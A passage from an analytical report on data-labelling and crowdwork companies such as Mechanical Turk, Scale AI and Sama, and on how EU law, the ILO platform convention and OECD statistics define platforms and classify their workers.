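The agreement is also relevant to the automation criterion, because it let Amazon keep clients' tasks and workers' answers and use them to improve its own machine-learning products. Amazon, like its clients, could therefore have used the data to automate work, though the clause doesn't show how far it did so. Workers were also automating tasks, against the rules. A 2023 study by researchers in Switzerland estimated that up to 46 per cent of them were using AI models to complete tasks, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the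 human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Clients who thought they were paying for human judgement may often have received a model's output instead.

### Clickworker and data workers in Egypt

Clickworker has moved from a marketplace toward supervised projects, and its workers often do their tasks in another company's software. One example is Microsoft's UHRS, which more respondents in *Data Work in Egypt* had used than any other platform. People reach UHRS through vendors such as Clickworker, Appen and OneForma. The vendor registers the workers, pays them and answers their questions, while the workers get their tasks through Microsoft's software.

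For UHRS work, Microsoft and Clickworker split the second criterion. Microsoft runs the software that puts people to work and is also the client that wants the data. Clickworker knows who the workers are and handles their money. It seems better to say that the two companies run one platform together, since neither could put the workers to work alone. A strict reading would instead make Microsoft the platform and Clickworker something closer to a recruitment agency.

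The Egyptian research is the fullest recent account of people who work this way. The researchers posted a 133-question Arabic questionnaire as a task on Microworkers and Clickworker. Between May and September 2024 they collected 639 complete responses, 347 from Microworkers and 292 from Clickworker. They then held ten online focus groups on pay and professional identity, with about 26 participants in all.

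About three-quarters of the respondents were men, and a similar share were between 18 and 34. They spent an average of 12.3 hours a week on platforms and earned $58.76 a month, against a national minimum wage of about $147. Nearly half had another job, yet three-quarters said they depended on platforms to pay their bills.

Their income was also erratic. The researchers measured how much each person's earnings had varied over three months, and the largest group fell into the most volatile category. Nearly half had earned less than $30 in the previous month. Receiving the money was also difficult, and 120 respondents had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to transfer it.

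The report recommends that platforms stop letting clients set pay, award bonuses and reject work in ways that seem arbitrary, which suggests that clients hold much the same powers as they did on Mechanical Turk. But platforms can still exclude workers. One participant recalled that workers had complained together about a cut in rates and "took a ban". Another said that platforms designed their tools to limit contact between workers, who had built their own groups on Facebook and WhatsApp instead.

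The researchers recruited on two marketplaces, so the survey doesn't cover people who label data in company offices in Cairo. It may also miss people who tried the work and gave up, so actual earnings could be lower than reported.

### Scale AI

Scale AI sells labelled data to AI developers, and for years it recruited many of its workers through a site called Remotasks. Journalists at The Verge found in 2023 that Kenyans who worked for the site did not know that Scale AI owned it. At the time neither company's website mentioned the other, according to Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*. Projects had code names such as "Crab Generation", so workers often could not tell what they were helping to build. According to Mushro, Scale AI also reaches workers through Outlier, a site for more advanced tasks.

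On Mechanical Turk, clients offered a price. Former Scale AI employees said the company set the price through "a surge-pricing-like mechanism", which took account of how many annotators were available and how quickly the client needed the data. This is much closer to Uber's pricing than to Mechanical Turk's. The price responds to supply and demand, but workers see only the result and have no client to bargain with.

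Software also controlled access to the work. When a reporter from MIT Technology Review opened a Remotasks account, a timer appeared with no obvious way to pause it. Workers who took too long lost the task to someone else. One Kenyan regularly woke every few hours at night to check for new jobs. Mushro describes a mother in Caracas who logged in at four in the morning and found that all the tasks were gone if she was 15 minutes late. Even if she got one, her pay depended on how reviewers judged her work.

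Better-qualified workers do not seem to be controlled less closely. *Zuckerbergs gullgutt overvåker europeiske IT-arbeidere* (Bech-Nielsen, 2026), an article in the Norwegian outlet Digi, describes a report which concluded that Scale AI closely monitors highly educated data workers in Europe.

Scale AI has changed direction. Its founder, Alexandr Wang, left for Meta in 2025. In July 2026 the company appointed a former Google Cloud executive as chief executive. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, read the appointment as a turn toward selling AI to ordinary businesses. In December the company laid off dozens of people from the team that refines models for AI laboratories. A spokesman said the company was still investing in this business and was restructuring the team to suit its customers (Faisal, 2026, *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data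 Jobs in Fresh Restructuring*).

Some of Scale AI's newer business is not data work. *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, a post by Mohamed on the company's blog, describes a framework for helping government agencies decide how much of an AI system to build, buy or blend, which a consultancy could also do. Scale AI is therefore a platform when it sends tasks to annotators and a software company or adviser when it helps an agency. This is another reason to apply the criteria to a working relationship and not to a whole company.

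Meta's investment, which Mushro calls a partial acquisition, also complicates the market side, because a client that owns part of its supplier is no longer simply buying on the open market. Yet Faisal still names Meta's rivals OpenAI and Google among the laboratories the team served. The deal may not change anything for an annotator in Caracas, who had no say over the price before it either.

### Surge AI and Mercor

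Surge AI and Mercor are among the newer companies that supply workers chosen for their knowledge. Privacy International distinguishes workers who label general material from experts, such as doctors who label medical data or lawyers who label legal answers. According to The Next Web, the newer firms sell selected workforces and expert annotation, whereas Mechanical Turk sold tasks at a few cents each.

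On an open marketplace such as Mechanical Turk, workers chose their clients from a list. Today's companies that sell expertise have to choose their workers first, as an employer does, and then offer them projects. But their offers of work are much less firm than an employer's. Mushro names Mercor among the companies that advertise "jobs" but in practice offer occasional gigs, with long waits after workers sign up.

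It may also be unclear who is buying the work. Privacy International reports speculation that Surge AI, whose clients have included Microsoft, is the parent of the recruitment sites Taskup.ai and DataAnnotation.tech. If so, a lawyer who writes test questions for one of these sites might be working on behalf of Surge AI, for the benefit of one of its clients.

Data-work companies set the rates they pay, but local wages largely determine how high those rates have to be, even for expert work. Privacy International contrasts rates of $23 an hour for expert Finnish speakers with $5.64 for expert Bulgarian writers. The tasks may differ, but a gap that large suggests that companies pay roughly what it takes to attract people in each country.

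These conclusions are less certain than those about Mechanical Turk, because the evidence comes mostly from outsiders and covers recruitment more than daily management.

### Sama and the outsourcing firms in Africa

Sama is a business process outsourcing company based in San Francisco with a large operation in Kenya. Unlike the companies above, it employs its workers. They have moderated Facebook posts for Meta. Some also classified disturbing text to train the systems behind ChatGPT, for less than $2 an hour according to a Time investigation. Sama calls itself an "ethical AI company". Fairwork described "a broader culture of fear" there, though it noted that managers had promised improvements.

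Pidoux and colleagues (2026) set out to map companies of this kind in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*. Over seven months from August 2024, university researchers worked with the data-rights group PersonalData.IO and the African Content Moderators Union. They gathered information from company websites but relied on union members to find the companies, since some change their names and others describe themselves only as call centres. People with "customer service representative" in their contracts may moderate content and label data in the same job.

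They identified 17 firms. Six have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America, four in Europe, one in the Middle East and one in South-east Asia. Ten have active operations in Africa, together covering 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Others, such as Sigma AI and Toloka, have no African offices and use workers there remotely. The map therefore includes both outsourcing companies and crowd platforms, which Pidoux and colleagues distinguish by whether people or algorithms manage the workers.

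Parts of the map should be read with caution. The paper lists Africashore as having more than three million employees, which would make it the largest private employer in the world, so the paper's figures on company size are unreliable. Pidoux and colleagues conclude that the industry mainly serves North America and Europe, but they had client information for only seven firms, and some of those clients, such as Standard Bank and Vodacom, are South African. An office in a country is also not evidence that data work is done there, because these companies sell other services too.

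The accompanying survey covers a much narrower group than the map. Of its 81 respondents, 78 had worked as content moderators and 67 were out of work when they replied. Of the 66 who gave a location, 62 were in Kenya. The survey is best read as evidence about former moderators in Nairobi and similar offices, and mainly about Sama, where 48 respondents had worked.

| Question | What respondents reported |
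|---|---|
| Length of contract | 15 of 63 had contracts under three months; 14 of these were at Sama |
| Renewals | 20 of 55 had renewed three or more times; 18 of these were at Sama |
| Working day | 38 of 62 worked more than eight hours |
| Monthly pay | 34 of 58 earned $251 to $500, and 13 earned less; the Kenyan average is $590 |
| Main complaints | Low pay (89 per cent), emotional stress (86 per cent), fear of reprisal (83 per cent) |

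The most useful finding for the definition is that Sama seems to have kept many of the same people on through a series of very short contracts. This gives an employer some of the flexibility of a marketplace, because it can let contracts lapse when a client leaves. Two of the paper's co-authors lost their jobs at Sama when their project moved to a competitor, Majorel. On a marketplace, the tasks would simply stop appearing, but the client's decision would have the same effect on workers' income.

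Inside the office, however, Sama deals with its staff as a firm rather than as a hybrid of market and firm. Workers do not choose tasks or prices, and most respondents worked on site for at least part of the week. One former manager in the industry described enforcing a quota of 50 tasks a day by pressuring the team directly. The work is thoroughly taskified, and moderators' decisions become training data for software that detects harmful content.

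### Labelling inside Meta

Companies do some data work in-house. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Meta had engineers in the 6,500-person unit labelling data. The engineers were very angry, and even the company's chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious". Meta had them do this work although it had invested in one of the best-known labelling companies and its engineers' time is far more expensive than crowd workers' time.

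Coase's theory suggests that assigning this work to a company's own staff may still cost less than contracting for it if the labels require knowledge that is hard to put into instructions, or if the project is too sensitive to show to outsiders. Whatever Meta's reasons were, the case is a helpful control because it has the tasks and the automation without any market between the worker and the company that wants the data.

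### From general crowds to full service

In 2019 and again in 2022, the German design researcher Florian Schmidt examined how makers of self-driving cars bought labelled data. He described a shift from general-purpose crowds to full-service providers. With a general-purpose crowd, the client writes the instructions, sets the price and checks the results. A full-service provider does all this and delivers finished data.

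That shift has continued for the larger and more demanding clients. According to The Next Web, Krista Pawloski, a data worker and organiser with the advocacy group Turkopticon, said that Mechanical Turk had been declining for years as Amazon put less into improving it and workers moved to competitors. Prolific has added a managed service, and Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor built their businesses on supplying selected workers and finished data.

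But the older model survives in places. Some insurance and travel companies still relied on Mechanical Turk when Amazon gave them 35 days to leave. Prolific still lets clients run their own jobs, and the Egyptian researchers found hundreds of active workers on Microworkers and Clickworker within a few months. Full service may not be the last stage, since Scale AI is putting more effort into complete AI systems for businesses and governments.

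The shift moves decisions from the client to the provider, and so from the market end of the range toward the firm end. Workers do not necessarily get anything in return. Remotasks set its annotators' pay, timed them and judged their work, yet when it left Kenya, some annotators said it owed them for hours of work and gave them no way to claim the money.

### How the companies compare

| | Mixes market and firm | Software puts people to work | Small tasks that produce data | Strives toward automation |
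|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, until September 2026 | Yes, nearer the market | Yes | Yes | Depends on the client |
| Clickworker | Yes, nearer the firm on supervised projects | Yes, but sometimes Microsoft's software | Yes | Mostly |
| Scale AI's annotation business | Yes, nearer the firm | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Surge AI and Mercor | Yes, nearer the firm | Probably | Partly, since expert work varies | Yes |
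| Sama | No, except along the whole supply chain | Mostly no; people manage | Yes | Yes, by its clients |
| Meta's own engineers | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

Nearly every row meets the automation criterion. The main exceptions are surveys and similar jobs on the marketplaces, and even those might meet it on a broad reading. The researchers in Egypt count paid likes and views on social media as data work because these train the algorithms that recommend posts. By that standard, hardly any online task would fail. The result also partly reflects the choice of companies, since any company that supplies AI developers helps automate something. The criterion would exclude more companies in a sample that included Etsy or a taxi cooperative.

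Taskification applies almost as widely, and it fits less well only where experts design their own work. It describes Sama's moderators and Clickworker's crowd equally well, so it cannot be used to distinguish an employer from a marketplace.

The software criterion separates Sama from the crowd companies, but applying it takes detailed knowledge of the working day. A quota of 50 tasks could come from a supervisor, a program, or a supervisor reading a program's figures.

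Of the four criteria, the mixture of market and firm distinguishes the companies best, provided it is applied strictly. It excludes Sama and Meta's engineers and ranks the others by how many decisions the provider keeps. The clearest sign is who sets the price. Clients set it on Mechanical Turk, while Scale AI's own system set it on Remotasks. Contracts and workers' accounts are usually enough to establish this.

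All six rows would pass under the looser 2025 wording, in which a platform can be a firm, a marketplace or anything in between. Tubaro and colleagues thus relaxed the criterion that most distinguishes these companies. Their reason, which the Kenyan survey supports, is that a moderator on a contract of under three months can lose their income almost as abruptly as an annotator whose tasks have moved to another country.

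## How the law decides whether a platform is a firm

Courts, lawmakers and statisticians also have to tell platforms from ordinary firms. Their decisions can determine whether a company needs a taxi licence and whether its workers can claim the minimum wage. A government that doesn't count platform workers cannot know whether its policies reach them. Legal and statistical definitions differ from the four criteria, but nearly all of them depend on how far a company controls or organises the work.

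### What made Uber a transport company

In 2014 an association of professional taxi drivers in Barcelona sued Uber for unfair competition. Uber was connecting passengers with amateur drivers who used their own cars, and neither Uber nor the drivers had the licences required for taxi services there. EU law protects electronic services, such as a booking website, from many national restrictions, but it does not protect transport in the same way. The Spanish judge asked the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether Uber provided an electronic service or transport.

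In *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the European Court of Justice accepted that connecting a driver with a passenger is in principle a separate service from driving. It still classed Uber's service as transport, because Uber had what EU Law Radar's *Case C-434/15, Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi* calls "decisive influence" over the drivers' working conditions. Cities could therefore require a licence.

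Two years later the Court of Justice of the European Union reached the opposite result for Airbnb. A French tourism association had complained that the company was acting as an estate agent without the licence that French law required. The court explained in a press release that Airbnb had no decisive influence over rents or over the choice of hosts and homes. In *Kā Airbnb atšķiras no Uber* ("How Airbnb differs from Uber"), Kalniņa identifies these as the main differences between the two companies.

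| Fact | Uber | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The company set at least the maximum fare | Hosts set the rent; the company offered an optional estimate |
| Choice of supplier | The company had some control over cars and drivers, and could exclude drivers | The company did not select hosts or homes |
| Need for the app | Amateur drivers would not have offered the trips without it | Hosts could also use estate agents, advertisements or other websites |
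| Payment | The company collected the fare and paid the driver part of it | The company collected the rent and passed it on |
| Result | A transport service | An electronic service |

Uber and Airbnb both handled customers' payments, so collecting payment did not decide the matter. The main factors were whether the platform controlled prices and whether it selected the providers. The argument that drivers and passengers needed the app is weaker, since passengers in Barcelona could always take a taxi.

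The court applied the same reasoning to a Romanian company, Star Taxi App, in 2020. Its app connected passengers with licensed taxi drivers, but the company neither set nor collected the fares, so the judges treated it as an intermediary. The passenger's trip is much the same with either company, so the legal test, like the first of the four criteria, depends on who makes the decisions.

By analogy with the Uber ruling, Mechanical Turk would have been an intermediary, because clients set the pay, and Remotasks would have been a supplier of labelled data. But the ruling concerned licences and did not make the drivers employees. A company can provide transport through people who are genuinely self-employed.

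### The EU's definition of a digital labour platform

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, deals with the workers. A directive sets rules that each member state must write into its own law. Under this one, a digital labour platform is a person or company whose service meets four requirements:

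1. The service reaches people at least partly by electronic means, such as a website or an app.
2. The provider acts at the request of whoever receives the service.
3. Organising paid work by individuals, online or in a particular place, is a "necessary and essential component" of the service.
4. The provider uses automated systems to monitor workers or to make decisions about them.

Almost any company that sends labelled images to a client over the internet meets the first two requirements. The third excludes more companies. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the European Union's rules, organising work means at least playing a significant part in matching a customer's demand with a worker. The definition excludes websites that only display advertisements, short-term rental sites, sites where people resell their belongings, and organisers of volunteers.

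The automation requirement is broad because it includes software that only supports a human decision. A labelling office where a supervisor reads each worker's speed off a screen would therefore meet the requirement, though it is a doubtful case under the four-part definition.

A literal reading of the directive could therefore treat an outsourcing company with salaried staff as a platform. That reading would be about as broad as the 2025 academic wording. The recitals suggest a narrower one, since they distinguish platforms from traditional ways of organising a service and refer to matching clients with people available for a specific task.

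Data work is clearly in scope. The recitals cite tagging as an example of the small tasks that platforms split up and distribute to a crowd. They also allow for a platform that is its own customer or serves another company in its group, which fairly describes Microsoft when it runs UHRS to get data for its own use.

### The presumption of employment

Meeting the definition doesn't make a company an employer. A worker who goes to court must first point to facts that indicate direction and control, as national law understands those terms. The court then presumes that an employment relationship exists, and the company has to prove otherwise, because it knows how its software assigns and prices work and the worker usually does not. The presumption applies only to the period from 2 December 2026, and member states need not use it in tax, criminal or social security cases.

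Platform workers have some rights even if they are self-employed. They can ask for an explanation of an automated decision, and only a human may decide to suspend or close their account. They can also take their ratings and reviews to another company, which would weaken a platform's hold over its workers if rival platforms accepted them.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt the necessary laws, but only four met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). By the day before the deadline, Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted them (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*) groups with those three.

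About half of the other countries were debating bills, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had said the country would be late. The EU's court can fine governments for such delays, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a whistle-blower directive. Workers cannot normally rely on a directive in a lawsuit against a private company, so those in the late countries depend on existing national law for now.

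Courts and regulators can do a lot with existing law. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that couriers for the delivery company Glovo were employees, and in August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million over automated suspensions of drivers.

### The international convention of June 2026

The International Labour Organization (ILO) adopted its first standard on platform work on 12 June 2026, according to Eurofound (2026), the EU agency for research on working conditions. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) gives the fullest early reading of the text. De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations and drafted a proposed convention for a trade union confederation, so the paper tends to favour workers where the wording is open to interpretation.

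Under Convention No. 193, a digital labour platform is a person or company that uses automated decision-making systems to organise and/or facilitate paid work at a customer's request. The verb "facilitate" makes this definition broader than the EU's, though according to De Stefano the negotiating record supports leaving out plain noticeboards and job boards. The Convention's software requirement looks narrower than the EU's, because a system that only monitors workers meets the EU's requirement but does not clearly count as making decisions.

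The convention covers both employees and self-employed workers and contains no presumption of employment. States must ensure that workers are classified correctly, based mainly on how they work and are paid in practice rather than on what the contract calls them. Employees must receive at least the minimum wage, but for the self-employed a state need only "give consideration" to such a measure. Both groups can get a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm them, and a review when a platform withholds money or closes their account. De Stefano reads the requirement of "appropriate human involvement" as ruling out a review by the same software.

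Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the activities covered. However, the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains that the convention binds only states that ratify it. Under the convention, the terms of cross-border work should "preferably" follow the law of the country where the person works, which leaves a state room to accept a contract under foreign law.

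### Counting platform workers

Statisticians need a definition they can apply to survey respondents in any country, whatever the local law. The OECD's *Handbook on Measuring Digital Platform Employment and Work* defines digital platform work as productive activity on or through a platform that "controls and/or organizes essential aspects" of the activity, for at least one hour in the period surveyed. These aspects include access to clients, evaluation, tools, payment and the distribution of work.

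An Uber driver does platform work, but a tutor who teaches over Zoom does not, because Zoom does not find the pupils, take the money or collect ratings. Doctolib, a French site for medical appointments, falls in between because it matches patients with doctors but does not rate them. The handbook leaves such cases to whoever designs the survey. This flexibility suits a changing field, but it could make figures from two countries that use the handbook hard to compare.

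The handbook counts unpaid volunteers as platform workers, but the EU does not. Among paid workers, the handbook separates a platform's own employees from external workers. Some external workers are "dependent contractors", who have commercial contracts but rely on a platform that may set their prices or control their access to clients. Statisticians have already adopted this category between employee and independent business, but it gives workers no legal rights.

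### How these definitions compare with the four criteria

| Definition | Control of the work | Software | Small tasks | Producing data | Automation as an aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-part definition | A mix of market and firm | Software as a service | Required | Required | Required |
| EU court's test | Decisive influence | Relevant as the means of connection | Absent | Absent | Absent |
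| Platform Work Directive | Organising the work; control triggers the presumption | Automated monitoring or decisions | An example in the recitals | Absent | Absent |
| ILO convention | Organising or facilitating the work | Automated decisions | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| OECD handbook | Controlling or organising essential aspects | An interface with tools and ratings | Absent | Absent | Absent |

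Both the directive and the convention restrict what companies may do with workers' personal data, whereas the academic concern is that the work itself produces data for someone else to use. No legal or statistical definition requires tasks to be small, and none mentions automation as an aim.

Leaving automation out of these rules makes sense for their purposes. A courier who falls off a bicycle needs insurance whether or not the company hopes to replace couriers with robots, and if that aim mattered, a company could escape the rules by denying it. But the omission disadvantages data workers, because the rules do not entitle them to a share of what the systems they train earn, or to compensation if those systems later take over their jobs.

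### Three data workers

A student in Lyon might label photographs on Clickworker, a lawyer in Milan might write grading rubrics for a company that sells expert data, and an annotator might be employed by a company in Antananarivo that works for a French start-up.

| | Platform Work Directive | ILO convention | OECD handbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student in Lyon | Covered once France adopts a law; employment uncertain | Covered if France ratifies | External platform worker |
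| Lawyer in Milan | Covered now; employment possible | Covered if Italy ratifies | External platform worker, perhaps a dependent contractor |
| Annotator in Antananarivo | Not covered | Covered only if Madagascar ratifies and the employer counts as a platform | Employee; a platform worker only if the employer counts as a platform |

The student's difficulty is that neither Clickworker nor its clients hold all of an employer's powers. Clients choose the tasks and judge the answers, while Clickworker handles accounts and payment. The presumption concerns the platform's control, so Clickworker could try to rebut it by showing how much the clients decide.

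A German case suggests that this defence may fail. In December 2020 the Federal Labour Court ruled that a man who photographed product displays in shops through a crowdwork platform had been the platform's employee. He could refuse any job, but the jobs were small and fully specified, and the platform's rating levels gave him a reason to keep accepting them, because people on higher levels could take several at once and earn more per hour. The court used taskification as evidence of control, although it is not part of the EU's definition.

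The lawyer can more easily show that she is an employee if the company chose her, set her rate and had its own reviewers score her rubrics. If she negotiated her fee, worked for several clients and organised the project herself, she is probably self-employed. Her expertise and income are not enough to determine her status. Even if she is found to be self-employed, a person, not a program, must make any decision to close her account.

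The annotator benefits least from these rules. The directive applies only to work performed in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. A presumption of employment would not help the annotator either, because they already have an employment contract with a company that has the French start-up as a customer.

The case of the French worker who checked a voice assistant through a chain of five companies shows that distance and subcontracting are separate problems. The rules would cover the Chinese platform because the worker was in the EU, and the Spanish and Italian companies would probably count as intermediaries. Member states must give people who work through intermediaries the same protection as those who contract directly with the platform, if appropriate by making the companies jointly liable for what they owe. The American client would still owe the worker nothing under these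 rules.

### A third status between employee and contractor

Hagiu and Wright examine worker misclassification and the proposal for a legal status between employee and contractor in *The status of workers and platforms in the sharing economy* (2019). Their controlling-versus-enabling model helps show why the classification matters. In one case worked through earlier, the surplus was 1.625 when the platform made a transferable decision, such as how much to spend on the car, and 1.5 when the worker made it.

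Suppose the law treats the worker as an employee whenever the platform has that control, and that employment costs the company 0.2 more than the protections are worth to the worker. Control now yields 1.425, so the company hands over the decision and uses contractors, even though the service was better when the company decided. A company that misclassifies the worker, by keeping control but calling the worker a contractor, gets the whole 1.625, and the worker gets no protection.

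A third status with half the protections might cost a net 0.1. The company would then keep control, producing a surplus of 1.525, and the worker would gain some rights that a contractor lacks, which is the best case for the reform.

A third status can also weaken a worker's protection. If employment had cost only 0.1, the company would already have been employing the worker, which would yield 1.525. A third status that costs 0.05 yields 1.575, so the company moves its employee into the weaker category. The reform's overall effect depends on how many workers gain protection and how many lose it.

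Italy had an intermediate category between employment and self-employment for decades, and companies used it to replace employees with cheaper staff until a reform in 2015 curtailed the practice. Britain's experience is more encouraging. Its "worker" status entitles Uber drivers to the minimum wage and paid holidays, but not to protection against unfair dismissal. However, the drivers needed years of litigation to obtain that status, and a third category creates a second boundary for lawyers to dispute.

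The model also leaves out much of the reason for labour law. It assumes that the platform always pays workers just enough to accept the job, so legal protection cannot improve their position overall. The EU says it introduced the presumption because platforms and workers have unequal power. Governments also lose up to €4 billion a year in uncollected taxes and social contributions, according to a European Commission estimate cited by Simet and Bacciarelli. The ILO convention attaches some rights to platform work itself, instead of creating a third status, and leaves the rest to depend on correct classification.

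### Responsibility along the supply chain

Tubaro and colleagues call policies that rely only on reclassification "one-sided" and argue for a mix of measures suited to local conditions. Employees at outsourcing firms work in poor conditions, which supports this view. An obvious addition is supply-chain due diligence, which requires a large company to look for abuses among its suppliers and act on them.

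Since 2017, French law has required large companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to people and the environment, including harm at suppliers with which they have an established relationship. The law applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries. Unions and others affected can ask a court to enforce the duty. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan, in a case a union brought after undocumented workers were found at subcontractors.

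The EU adopted its own due diligence directive in 2024, which originally covered companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. Before it took effect, lawmakers agreed in December 2025 to raise the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, drop the common EU rules on civil liability, and delay compliance until July 2029. For companies from outside the EU, the only test is their turnover within the EU, so the law can reach the largest American buyers of data work.

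It will miss many smaller ones. AIView, the shop-security start-up, had only about 50 employees, which is below any plausible threshold, and could hardly have audited its four foreign suppliers anyway.

Due diligence laws can influence how the buyers they cover order work, which employment law cannot. A client that ordered more steadily would remove one cause of the short contracts in Madagascar. But a client worried about liability might switch suppliers instead of improving conditions at its current one, and workers would lose their jobs, as some did at Sama. These laws would also do little about low pay that matches local wages.
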